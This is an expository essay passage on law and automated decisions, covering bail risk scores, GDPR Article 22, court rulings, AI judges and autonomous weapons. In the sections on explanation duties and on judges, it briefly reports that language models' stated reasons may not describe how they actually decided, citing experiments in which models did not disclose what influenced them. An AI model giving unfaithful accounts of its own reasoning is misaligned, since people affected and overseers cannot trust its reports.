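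Results from real courts have been much less impressive. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed appearances and crime before trial rose. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a risk assessment in only some cases. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The researchers also estimated that replacing the judge with either the risk assessment or a large language model would have made the decisions worse.

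These results do not refute the New York study. The Wisconsin assessment was a simple points system, much cruder than the New York algorithm, and in both places a judge still made the decision, so even a good algorithm would not change much if judges ignored it. Still, anyone who recommends software for its outcomes should want evidence from the court that will use it, and the better field evidence gives little reason to expect gains like those in the simulation.

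### A different question, or no judgment at all

Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi object to the comparison itself in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024). They argue that software relies too heavily on what can be expressed in numbers, which changes what is being decided, so it does not make the same decisions as people with the bias removed. In the benefits case, an official might ask how hard the month had been for the mother. To automate this, an agency would need something it could record, such as the number of days her child spent in hospital. The software might then be more accurate than the official, but it would be answering a different question.

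This is a strong objection to many statistical scores. It applies less to the New York study, because the law there had already limited the question to whether the defendant would return, although a judge might reasonably have cared that he would lose his job if jailed. A language model can read the mother's own account of her month, so it doesn't have to reduce her hardship to a number. But the agency would probably still use numbers to judge how well the model was working, and could easily end up choosing the model that did best on whatever was easiest to count.

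Ebrahimi Afrouzi raises a more basic objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024). A program that predicts the right result from patterns of syntax (the arrangement of words and symbols) has not made a judgment, even if it is always correct. Volokh sees no problem with a similar program. He imagines Judge Hal, which follows programmed legal rules, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedents. He would choose Robby if its opinions were more persuasive.

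A clerk might discover that the typeface of a claimant's letter predicts the correct decision every time, and stop reading the letters. No claimant would lose money she was entitled to, but she could still complain that nobody had considered her case. This may be the kind of wrong Weizenbaum had in mind when he wrote about bases no human being should accept. Volokh could reply that we distrust the clerk because typefaces don't really predict entitlement, and the method would soon fail. That explains part of our discomfort, but probably not all of it.

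Whether a language model resembles the clerk is a separate question. It learns from patterns in text, but the patterns that matter for a decision may track illness, hardship and the purpose of a deadline much more closely than a typeface does. The comparison with the clerk is less convincing if the model's decision changes when those facts change but not when only the wording does. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that even a system sensitive to all the right facts only manipulates symbols, but his objection would then be another version of the inner-state view.

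### Whose outcomes, and which model

Both Volokh's test and a bail simulation require someone to define a good outcome first. Volokh is fairly open about this. He calls his approach a form of utilitarianism about choosing judges, but adds that a panel of Kantians could use it to pick the judge whose results best fit their principles. He also suggests trying artificial arbitrators first, with a consumer group and a business group agreeing beforehand on test cases and acceptable results. This would work well if the groups can agree, but otherwise the choice of panel may largely determine which program wins.

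In the contract-advice experiment by John Rizner and Matthew Krzus, which Vanderbilt Law School describes, models that were not told to act as a lawyer differed widely on whether to break a contract for a better offer. GPT-5 always recommended breaking it, Gemini Pro did so 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 almost never did. Every model correctly calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001, so they apparently differed in how much weight they gave to keeping a promise.

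Lawyers have disagreed about this for more than a century, and more accurate software would not settle the disagreement. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks deliberately breaking a contract can wrong the other person in a way that money does not repair. A panel that agreed with Holmes would probably find GPT-5's advice more persuasive, and one that agreed with Shiffrin would prefer Claude's.

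Small changes to the instructions also changed the models' recommendations. When told to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 24.4 percentage points more often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it 21 points less often. A clause that fixed the compensation in advance made the models more likely to recommend breaking the contract, by 8.9 points on average. Such clauses also make people more willing to break a contract, perhaps because they take a stated price as permission.

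The models date from 2025 and newer ones may give different advice, so any claim that "AI" decides better or worse than people should be treated with care. A comparison tests one model with one set of instructions, and an agency that updates either needs to test again. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, and Krzus recommend that lawyers disclose which models and instructions they use and check important advice with several systems. They also suggest that parties to a contract could name a "model of record" in advance.

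Choosing a model for a court or an agency would affect far more people than choosing one for a contract. Christoph Winter's *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022) compares artificial judges with a benchmark of human ones. Winter is fairly optimistic about equal treatment, and thinks AI can make policymakers' trade-offs more visible even though its own workings are often opaque. He is much less sure how to protect judicial independence. A minister who wants benefits officials to accept fewer late forms has to change the regulations or persuade hundreds of people to read them more strictly, and some will refuse. If one model decides every case, she may only have to change its instructions.

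## Rights to contest or refuse an automated decision

The law may let a benefits claimant insist that a person look at her case. Legislators have used three forms of protection. A right of review allows software to decide first, but the claimant can then have a human reconsider the result. An opt-out lets her refuse an automated decision in advance. A ban prohibits software from making certain kinds of decisions, even if she would prefer it to.

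Which form is best depends on why one wants a human to decide. If the worry is mistakes, a right of review may be enough, since only people who think the software got their case wrong need to use it. If it is degrading for a machine to judge a person, review comes too late, because the machine has already judged her. An opt-out avoids this if she hears about it in time. But neither right helps people who never ask, and they may need help most. A ban protects them too, but it takes the choice away from anyone who would rather deal with a machine.

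### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

According to Shany in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), France was the first country to legislate on automated decisions. Its 1978 law on data processing and civil liberties covered decisions that involve assessing human conduct. It barred officials and companies from basing such decisions solely on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality, and it set a stricter rule for courts. It also let people find out and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

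In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive turned the French rule into an individual right. The right applied when software alone evaluated something about a person, such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work, and the resulting decision significantly affected them. There were exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a statute authorised. Each country implemented the directive through its own legislation, so the details varied.

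The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it has applied since 2018. It replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive and binds organisations directly. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right is broader than the directive's, which applied only when the software evaluated something personal about them. But the GDPR also added an exception for people who give explicit consent.

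It is not obvious which of the three forms Article 22 takes. The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that it is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody objects. But the phrase "right not to be subject" sounds like an opt-out, and Shany describes it as one. An opt-out would let a bank automate every loan refusal until somebody complained, whereas a prohibition requires the bank to qualify for an exception before it automates any.

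### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose a man applies on a bank's website for a €6,000 loan to replace the van he needs for work. The bank's software gets his score from a credit agency and, because the score is below the cut-off, sends a refusal within a minute.

The first step is to establish that there was a decision. The refusal is clearly a decision, but it is less clear whether the agency's score is also one.

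The decision must also be solely automated for Article 22 to apply. This one qualifies because nobody at the bank saw the application. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the bank could not avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the relevant data.

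Article 22 also requires the decision to have a legal or similarly significant effect. The man had no legal right to a loan, so the refusal may not have changed his legal position. It still qualifies because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Article 22 would probably not apply if the software had only decided not to show him an advertisement for a loan.

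The bank therefore needs one of three exceptions. It could argue that automation is necessary for entering into a contract because it receives thousands of applications, but the authorities read "necessary" narrowly, and a bank that could have staff assess applications will find necessity hard to show. It could cite a statute that authorises the decision. Or it could rely on the man's explicit consent, which has to be free, and it is doubtful that he was free to refuse if every bank made him tick the same box. The bank would have a stronger case if it offered a human assessment to anyone who left the box empty. If no exception applies, the refusal was unlawful, and the man does not need to prove that he would have repaid the loan.

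If the bank does have a valid exception based on contract or consent, he has the right to obtain human intervention, give his point of view and contest the decision, although the bank may still refuse him after a review. Stricter conditions apply if the software used sensitive data, such as information about his health.

For the woman whose form was late, the benefits agency would normally rely on a statute that authorises automated decisions. Article 22 requires such a statute to contain suitable safeguards, but it explicitly guarantees a right to human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent. The preamble says that safeguards should always include this right, but a preamble only guides interpretation and creates no duties. The woman may therefore have a weaker guarantee than the man who wants a van, even though she loses her only income and has no alternative to the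 agency, while he can try another bank.

### When a score is already a decision

If a customer asks the bank why his credit score was low, the bank may not know. The credit agency knows, but can reply that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice decided a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant, who then asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

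The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank would almost always refuse a consumer loan if the score was too low. The Court also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision. The law would then require an explanation from the bank, when only the agency could provide one. Two companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing one decision between them.

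This is a sensible answer to one version of the problem of many hands, since it places the duty on the company that controls the calculation. The ruling may also apply outside credit, to an agency that buys risk scores from a contractor and nearly always follows them. But strong reliance is a matter of degree, and the Court did not set a threshold. The case is easy if a low score leads to refusal 97% of the time, but much harder if it does so 60% of the time because staff also look at savings and employment. Shany takes the case as a sign that an algorithmic decision can be difficult to separate from other dealings with an algorithm.

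### What a company must explain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court explained what this means in a February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough.

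The Court held that the company must give her a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty. It may be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

The formula behind the risk score in the benefits case would mean little to most claimants. The woman would find it much more helpful to learn that her score was 0.35, that the agency stops payments at 0.30, and that her score would have been about 0.18 if she had not moved house. She could then object that she had moved to be nearer the hospital, or that she had not moved at all. Henning and Langenbach tested this kind of counterfactual explanation.

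Companies also may not refuse an explanation just by citing trade secrets. A company that thinks the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in knowing.

The judgment will be hardest to apply to language models. A model can easily write the woman a clear and concise letter, but the Court requires an explanation of the procedure that was "actually applied", and the model's stated reasons may not describe it. To comply, an agency might have to rerun her case with different facts and report which changes affected the decision.

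### Other versions of the right

Laws outside the EU resemble Article 22 but differ in when they apply and what they let people do. They include two treaties, the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention (Convention 108+) and the African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection (the Malabo Convention). The EU's 2024 AI Act, which puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, adds a right to an explanation in Article 86.

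| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can claim |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | No such decision without an exception, and usually human review if there is one |
| Convention 108+, Article 9 | Solely automated, with significant effects | To have her views taken into consideration |
| Malabo Convention, Article 14 | Solely automated evaluations of a person, with legal or substantial effects | No such decision |
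| China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Automated, with a major effect on her rights and interests | An explanation, and to reject a solely automated decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person decides | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

Convention 108+ gives a person the right not to face a significant automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This is closer to a right to a hearing than a right to a human. The distinction probably mattered little when the Council of Europe adopted the text in 2018, because hardly any software could consider someone's views. A language model that reads a claimant's letter and changes its decision because of it might satisfy the wording, while an official who ignores the letter might not. That depends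 on whether considering someone's views requires understanding, which is the question raised by the inner-state view.

The Malabo Convention follows the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive closely but omits its exceptions. China's Personal Information Protection Law comes closest to an opt-out. It also requires fair results and forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies even when an official makes the final decision, so it covers many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR misses. It does not give people a right to human review, although Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

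The treaties have had less effect than their wording suggests. Shany reports that the Malabo Convention entered into force in June 2023 with 15 member states. By December 2023, 31 states had ratified Convention 108+, seven fewer than it needed to take effect.

### The law in late 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also have let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision, so the man who wanted a van would have lost one of his best arguments.

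The member states did not accept this change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text omitted it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note, lists the GDPR amendments planned as of June, and none concerns Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that talks with the European Parliament will begin only after Parliament has agreed its own position. Article 22 is unchanged for now, but the Commission's version could come back during the talks.

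The EU has also delayed much of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert records that the Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as credit, benefits and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is uncertain how this affects the right to an explanation in Article 86. That right is not one of the technical duties for high-risk systems, so the delay may not apply to it directly. But it covers only high-risk systems, and people may struggle to use it before the rules for those systems apply.

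The United Kingdom has already done much of what the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. Organisations may now let software make significant decisions on almost any lawful basis if they tell people about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A general restriction remains for decisions that use sensitive data. Britain has largely replaced a default prohibition with a right of review, which leaves people about as well protected as before if they complain, but less protected if they don't.

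In the United States, the protection depends on the state. Virginia's consumer privacy law lets people opt out of profiling that contributes to significant decisions, including decisions about loans, but it exempts financial institutions subject to federal privacy law, so it would probably not help the man who wanted a van. Minnesota's law lets people question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, find out what they could have done to get a different decision.

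California finalised rules on automated decisions in 2025, as MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* reports. From 2027, businesses that use software in place of human judgment for significant decisions must generally let people opt out, but they can often avoid this by offering an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules treat an appeal as a near substitute for opting out, which is reasonable if the purpose is to correct mistakes, but not if people object to being judged by a machine at all.

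### California's ban on firing by software alone

California went further for employees on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision using the system's data or other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

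Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her speed has fallen by a fifth. A manager who checks might find that her scanner was faulty, and the warehouse would then have to drop the recommendation. The main advantage of this check over an opt-out or an appeal is that the packer does not have to ask for it. Few employees would refuse to let a new employer's software assess them.

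The Act does not define "primarily", so courts will face much the same question as with SCHUFA's scores. If the manager says the software's recommendation was only one of several factors, the duty to corroborate may not apply. The employer must also tell the packer afterwards that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. She can then request a description of the data about her.

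This law is narrower than its supporters first wanted. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a predecessor that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. The legislature narrowed the new bill further. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an early version entitled workers to a copy of the last twelve months of their data and let them sue for damages. The final version gives them a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The penalties include $500 per violation, which seems unlikely to worry a large employer unless it commits many.

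### The reasons lawmakers gave

Many of the justifications Shany finds in the records behind these laws concern the abuse of power, arbitrary results, discrimination and a lack of accountability. Others are that people cannot take part in the decision, and that a process without empathy offends human dignity by deciding about a person's "data shadow" instead of the person.

The official texts support some of these arguments more than others. When the European Commission first proposed the data protection directive in 1990, its explanation was mostly about participation. It feared that people would lose the ability to influence powerful institutions that made decisions based on the data held about them. In 1992, it added that a computer's output looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This concern is about how people respond to machines,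 so it would apply even if the machine were usually right.

The GDPR's preamble concentrates on quality and calls for organisations to use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data, reduce the risk of errors and prevent discrimination. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that Senator Jerry McNerney, the sponsor of California's new law, similarly said that AI systems have been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments". But he also said that AI must remain a tool that humans control, a claim about authority that does not depend on how many mistakes the software makes.

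Dignity is most prominent in Convention 108+. Its preamble mentions the need to secure human dignity, and its explanatory report says that people must not become mere objects of data processing. Weizenbaum had the same fear about machine therapy. For automated decisions, however, the report gives practical reasons: people should be able to show that their data are inaccurate or that a profile does not fit their situation.

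None of these passages mentions empathy or compassion, though Shany read more of the records than these examples, and some legislators surely care about both. The main European texts are based on concerns about error, bias, power, participation and, less prominently, dignity. Advocates who say the law already recognises a need for compassionate decision-makers are claiming more than most of its drafters wrote.

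The reason for requiring human review affects how long the law will last. If the reason is to correct errors, better software weakens the case for review, which is roughly Huq's view. Participation and control are more durable reasons, but they may require only that the person can speak and that someone with authority must listen.

### A new human right

Shany thinks the right to a human decision is becoming an international human right. Unlike an ordinary legal right, a human right belongs to everyone, cannot be lost through a person's status or conduct, and requires states to protect people from violations by others, including companies. He argues that new human rights also tend to need a moral case, a problem that the right would help to solve, and broad political support.

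He has a good deal of evidence that the right is spreading. Besides the treaties and statutes, he cites digital charters from Italy, Portugal and Spain, a 2022 EU declaration, and the 2022 American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included a human alternative to automated systems. But he describes the three charters as non-binding, and neither the EU declaration nor the Blueprint created enforceable rights. He also admits that lawmakers have seldom claimed broad international support for the right, and that countries still disagree about which decisions it covers, how much human involvement it requires, and whether it is a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. These disagreements make it hard to say that they all recognise the same right.

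A sceptic might also ask why a new right is necessary, since existing rights already prohibit biased or arbitrary decisions, whoever makes them. Shany says the right to a human decision is hard to derive from existing rights such as privacy or due process, but he defends it partly because it is related to due process, equality and dignity. The new right adds most when a decision is accurate, unbiased and well explained, but the person still wants a human to make it. In those cases, the argument has to rest on dignity or on objections to machines having authority over people, the justifications lawmakers have developed least.

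Shany acknowledges in his later white paper that many human rights advocates worry that creating new rights will cause "rights inflation". He replies that existing documents are either very general or very technical, and that stretching old rights to fit AI could overload them. He also sees two practical obstacles. Human rights law mainly binds states, while companies build and run most AI systems. Human rights law also usually relies on individual victims to complain, which works badly when the harm is spread over many people who may not know what caused it. For now, he recommends informal standards instead of a treaty.

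People can't object to an automated decision and ask for a human one unless they know that software decided their case. Shany therefore treats people's right to know when they are dealing with AI as a first step, but argues that this right may be meaningless unless they can also switch to a human.

This leads him to consider a broader right to human interaction, even when nobody is making a decision. A patient might want a human nurse, a pupil a human tutor, and a customer a person on the telephone. He argues mainly from the loss of empathy, solidarity, humour and friendship, so compassion has a much larger role in this proposal than in the laws on automated decisions. He is also more tentative about it. He accepts that not every preference should become a right, and he would exclude trivial cases such as film recommendations. He adds that the right may reflect a transitional phase in which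 people still regard human contact as normal and AI as the exception. If so, it might lose its basis once people get used to AI, although he expects demand for human contact to grow as it becomes scarcer.

Shany calls the scope of choice for individuals and societies a key question but leaves it open. A right that nobody can lose is mostly compatible with Article 22, which lets people consent to automated decisions, if people can choose whether to use the right. Someone who lets software assess her loan can still ask for a human next time, just as someone who never votes still has the right to vote. It would be different if she signed a contract giving up human review of every later decision.

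The price and delay of choosing a human matter just as much. Suppose the bank offers the man a loan at 6% if software decides, or at 9% after a three-week wait if a person does. He is formally free to choose, but if he needs the van to earn a living, he will probably accept the software. Human assessment costs more, so some difference in price may be fair. But if the right exists to protect dignity, it is strange to limit it to people who can pay more and wait.

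People may also claim a right to have AI used in their case. In the white paper, Shany suggests that the right to the highest attainable standard of health could support a claim to AI diagnosis, and that disabled people could claim AI services that help them to live independently. He mentions quick access to compensation as another example. A hospital can satisfy both patients who claim a right to AI and those who claim a right to a human decision-maker if it offers a doctor as well as an AI system. If it can afford only one, it would have to refuse some patients' claims, and calling both claims human rights would not help it choose between them.

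## Decisions reserved to humans: courts and the use of force

Article 22 lets people consent to an automated decision, but some lawyers and campaigners want to keep certain decisions for humans even when the person affected would prefer a machine. They have gone furthest with passing judgment in court and killing people in war.

### The score in Eric Loomis's file

The best-known American case on software in court restricts its use less than one might expect. Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he drove it only afterwards. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that the judge sentenced him to six years and cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk to the community. Loomis objected that he could not challenge COMPAS's method, which its maker kept secret,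 and that the score took his sex into account.

In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (July 2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that the use of a risk score at sentencing had not violated due process, because the judge had other, independent reasons for the sentence and the score had not been decisive. But the court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required written warnings on every report that contains one. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* mentions two of the court's concerns, that the risk factors may correlate with race and that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that a judge who considers a score must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record.

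In Wisconsin, a judge may consider a risk score when sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence. These limits rest on concerns about accuracy, individual treatment and explanation, not compassion. They are also hard to enforce, since nobody can check the sentencing judge's statement that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score.

### What European law reserves

In the preamble to the EU AI Act (2024), *Recital 61* says that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. The Act's binding list of high-risk systems covers software that helps a court research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. This wording implies that a judge decides, but it does not forbid other arrangements.

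The category is fairly broad. According to European Commission guidance, it includes a tool that uses similar past cases to suggest text for a judge's final decision. Makers cannot avoid the classification by splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules, because the test is how much the modules' combined output could influence the result.

Italy has a firmer rule. Article 15(1) of its Law 132 of 2025 always reserves to magistrates, who in Italy include prosecutors as well as judges, every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. The article makes no exception for consent, so an Italian court could not let a program decide a lawsuit between two companies even if both wanted it to.

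Under Article 14(2), which covers public administration, software may support an official's decision, but the official keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the result. An Italian claimant in the position of the woman with the late form would therefore have a named person to complain to. But if a contractor's model misread her letter, the official would bear all the responsibility for an error they may have had no way of noticing.

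Riva Crugnola (2026), in *La formazione tecnologica dei magistrati*, describes the Italian and European position as a "riserva di umanità", which reserves judicial decisions to humans and limits AI to secondary tasks. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”*, questions whether the Italian law can control the effects of AI on the courts, and finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply it. Uncertainty could arise, for example, when a judge asks a language model to summarise 2,000 pages of evidence. She still assesses the facts herself, but the model has selected most of the facts she will see.

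Guidance for judges also leaves decisions to humans. In October 2025, the governing council of the Italian judiciary (CSM) adopted its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia*, which include a judge's autonomy in deciding among their guiding principles and give fundamental rights and the independence and impartiality of the courts as reasons. Under English guidance from the same month, judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals also treat AI as an aid to judges, not a substitute. China's Supreme People's Court went further in 2022 and ruled out letting AI decide in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes.

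### Whether a fair trial needs a human judge

The European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, but does not specify that the tribunal's members must be human. When the Convention was signed in 1950, there was no alternative to human judges. Any argument that it requires a human judge must therefore be based on what the tribunal has to do.

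Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, assesses an AI court against each element of the right to a fair trial. An AI court would probably be faster, and would make no difference to legal representation or public hearings. Górski also thinks it could be as independent as a human court, because independence only means that nobody interferes with the decision. Programmers and data do shape the software, but judges are also shaped by their upbringing, education and prejudices, and experts can at least examine a program's data, which they can't do with a judge's mind.

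Górski thinks an AI court would fail on fairness. The European Court of Human Rights requires courts to hear the parties, which means properly examining their arguments and evidence. In one case from Azerbaijan, it criticised the national courts for poor reasoning. Górski thinks their real fault was ignoring the abuse of opening criminal proceedings just to revive an expired claim. Noticing such an abuse takes more than applying each rule correctly.

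Górski doubts that AI could do a judge's work. Evidence differs from case to case, and the meaning of one item can depend on all the others. Attitudes also change, so in disputes about free speech, for example, judges have to know how much exaggeration people currently accept. Courts also act as a check on government, and Górski thinks judges need a feeling for politics to know when to intervene.

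Most of Górski's argument is a claim about what AI could do in 2023. A current language model can often tell when an insult goes beyond normal political rudeness, and can connect one piece of evidence with another. Górski himself says that many humans cannot assess evidence properly. If software could do this reliably, his argument would mostly support letting it judge. The point about checking the government might still hold, because it concerns who should hold power, but it has little bearing on routine disputes such as an unpaid invoice.

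The legal scholar Elisabeth Paar argued in 2026 that AI lacks the social, legal and reason-giving capacities that a judge's role requires. She imagines the residents of a small town suing a chemical company because they think polluted groundwater has given them cancer. The judge has to question distressed families and rival scientists, decide whom to believe, interpret law that may leave several answers open, and justify the answer chosen.

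Paar thinks that when the law leaves a choice open, the judge must make it "from within", guided by their own sense of justice. She expects a trained system to pick whatever is statistically most likely and to treat the free choices of earlier judges as noise in the data. Even if the system found an identical earlier case, it would be copying another judge's choice, although the law entrusts that choice to the judge hearing the current case.

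Paar's most interesting argument is that giving reasons is part of deciding, not a report written afterwards, because a judge may not reach a result that she cannot justify in law. A model can produce text that looks like a legal opinion, but Paar does not count it as judicial reasoning unless it comes from the right kind of legal decision. Volokh's test, in which experts compare opinions without knowing who wrote them, would therefore miss what matters most to her.

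Paar's claim about deciding whom to believe is weak, because people detect lies from someone's manner only slightly better than chance, and she accepts that judges struggle with this. Her account of open choices fits programs that predict outcomes from old cases better than it fits a language model, which can take into account facts that no earlier case contained. The experiments in which models did not disclose what had influenced them support her distrust of the reasons AI gives. However, Volokh's imaginary program drafts an opinion for each possible result before choosing a result, so what it can justify does affect what it decides. Paar would probably reply that the program still doesn't understand the opinions, which brings the argument back to the inner-state view.

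Paar does not claim that humans are better in absolute terms, and she accepts that legislators could redefine what a judge does. Her argument can explain why software is not a judge in the current legal sense, but it does not show that a legislature would be wrong to create something else, such as an automated tribunal for small debts.

### A quick ruling or none

Suppose a customer refuses to pay a roofer €3,000 because the new roof leaks. A lawyer would cost more than that, and the court cannot hear the case for two years. The roofer might reasonably prefer to have a program rule next week, because he will never get a ruling from a judge. The right to a fair trial includes judgment within a reasonable time, so a delay of years may violate the same right that supposedly guarantees him a human judge.

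A voluntary system may not help the roofer much, though, because the customer gains from delay and has little reason to agree to a faster process. To help people like the roofer, the state would probably have to make the automated ruling compulsory, at least at first instance, and then it could no longer defend the ruling by pointing to consent. The state could also hire more judges. Sometimes the only choice is between an automated ruling and no ruling, but that is partly a result of what governments spend on courts.

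Courts have used AI in this way less than the publicity suggests. In 2019 newspapers reported that Estonia was building a robot judge for claims under €7,000, which Estonia's justice ministry later denied. In early 2023 a Colombian judge consulted ChatGPT about a child's medical costs, and an Indian judge consulted it about bail in a murder case. Both attracted attention, but both made the decisions themselves.

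Private arbitration, in which the parties choose who settles their dispute, has gone a little further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final version, so a person still formally decides the case.

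Consent ought to count for more in arbitration. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that people can give up some of the guarantees of a court if they freely agree to arbitrate, and an award does not set a precedent for other disputes. Some laws would still block an AI arbitrator. French law, for example, allows only natural persons to arbitrate domestic disputes. This rule was meant to keep companies from acting as arbitrators, so it does not show that legislators considered AI and rejected it.

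### Compassion and the decision to kill

In war, the person whose life is at stake has no say in who decides. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target is not an autonomous weapon, and autonomous weapons do not have to use AI.

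Human Rights Watch's case against fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012) centered on the argument that soldiers' compassion protects civilians in ways that written law doesn't. A dictator has to be careful because his soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd of their own people, but he wouldn't have to worry about robots refusing.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar case to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that decisions over life and death may require compassion and intuition, which humans might have and robots certainly do not. He also thought delegating these decisions would remove the moment when someone can stop and reconsider. Heyns recommended that states suspend work on weapons that make such decisions while they agreed on rules.

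George Orwell described sparing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War. He had the man in his sights, but the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell did not feel like shooting him. The laws of war would have allowed the shot, because the man was a combatant who had not surrendered. A weapon that obeyed those laws perfectly could still have killed him. Orwell showed mercy in the strict sense, and better target recognition would not make a weapon capable of it.

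The roboticist Ronald Arkin replied that human feelings in war do more harm than good. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target. It has no fear or anger to distort its judgment. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were much more likely to have done so. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

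Arkin also proposed a design in which a component called an ethical governor would check every planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and block any that broke them. Another component would imitate guilt. If the robot did more damage than expected, a stored value would rise, and above a certain level the robot could no longer use its weapons. Like guilt, this would make the robot more restrained after causing harm, though nobody would claim that the robot feels guilty.

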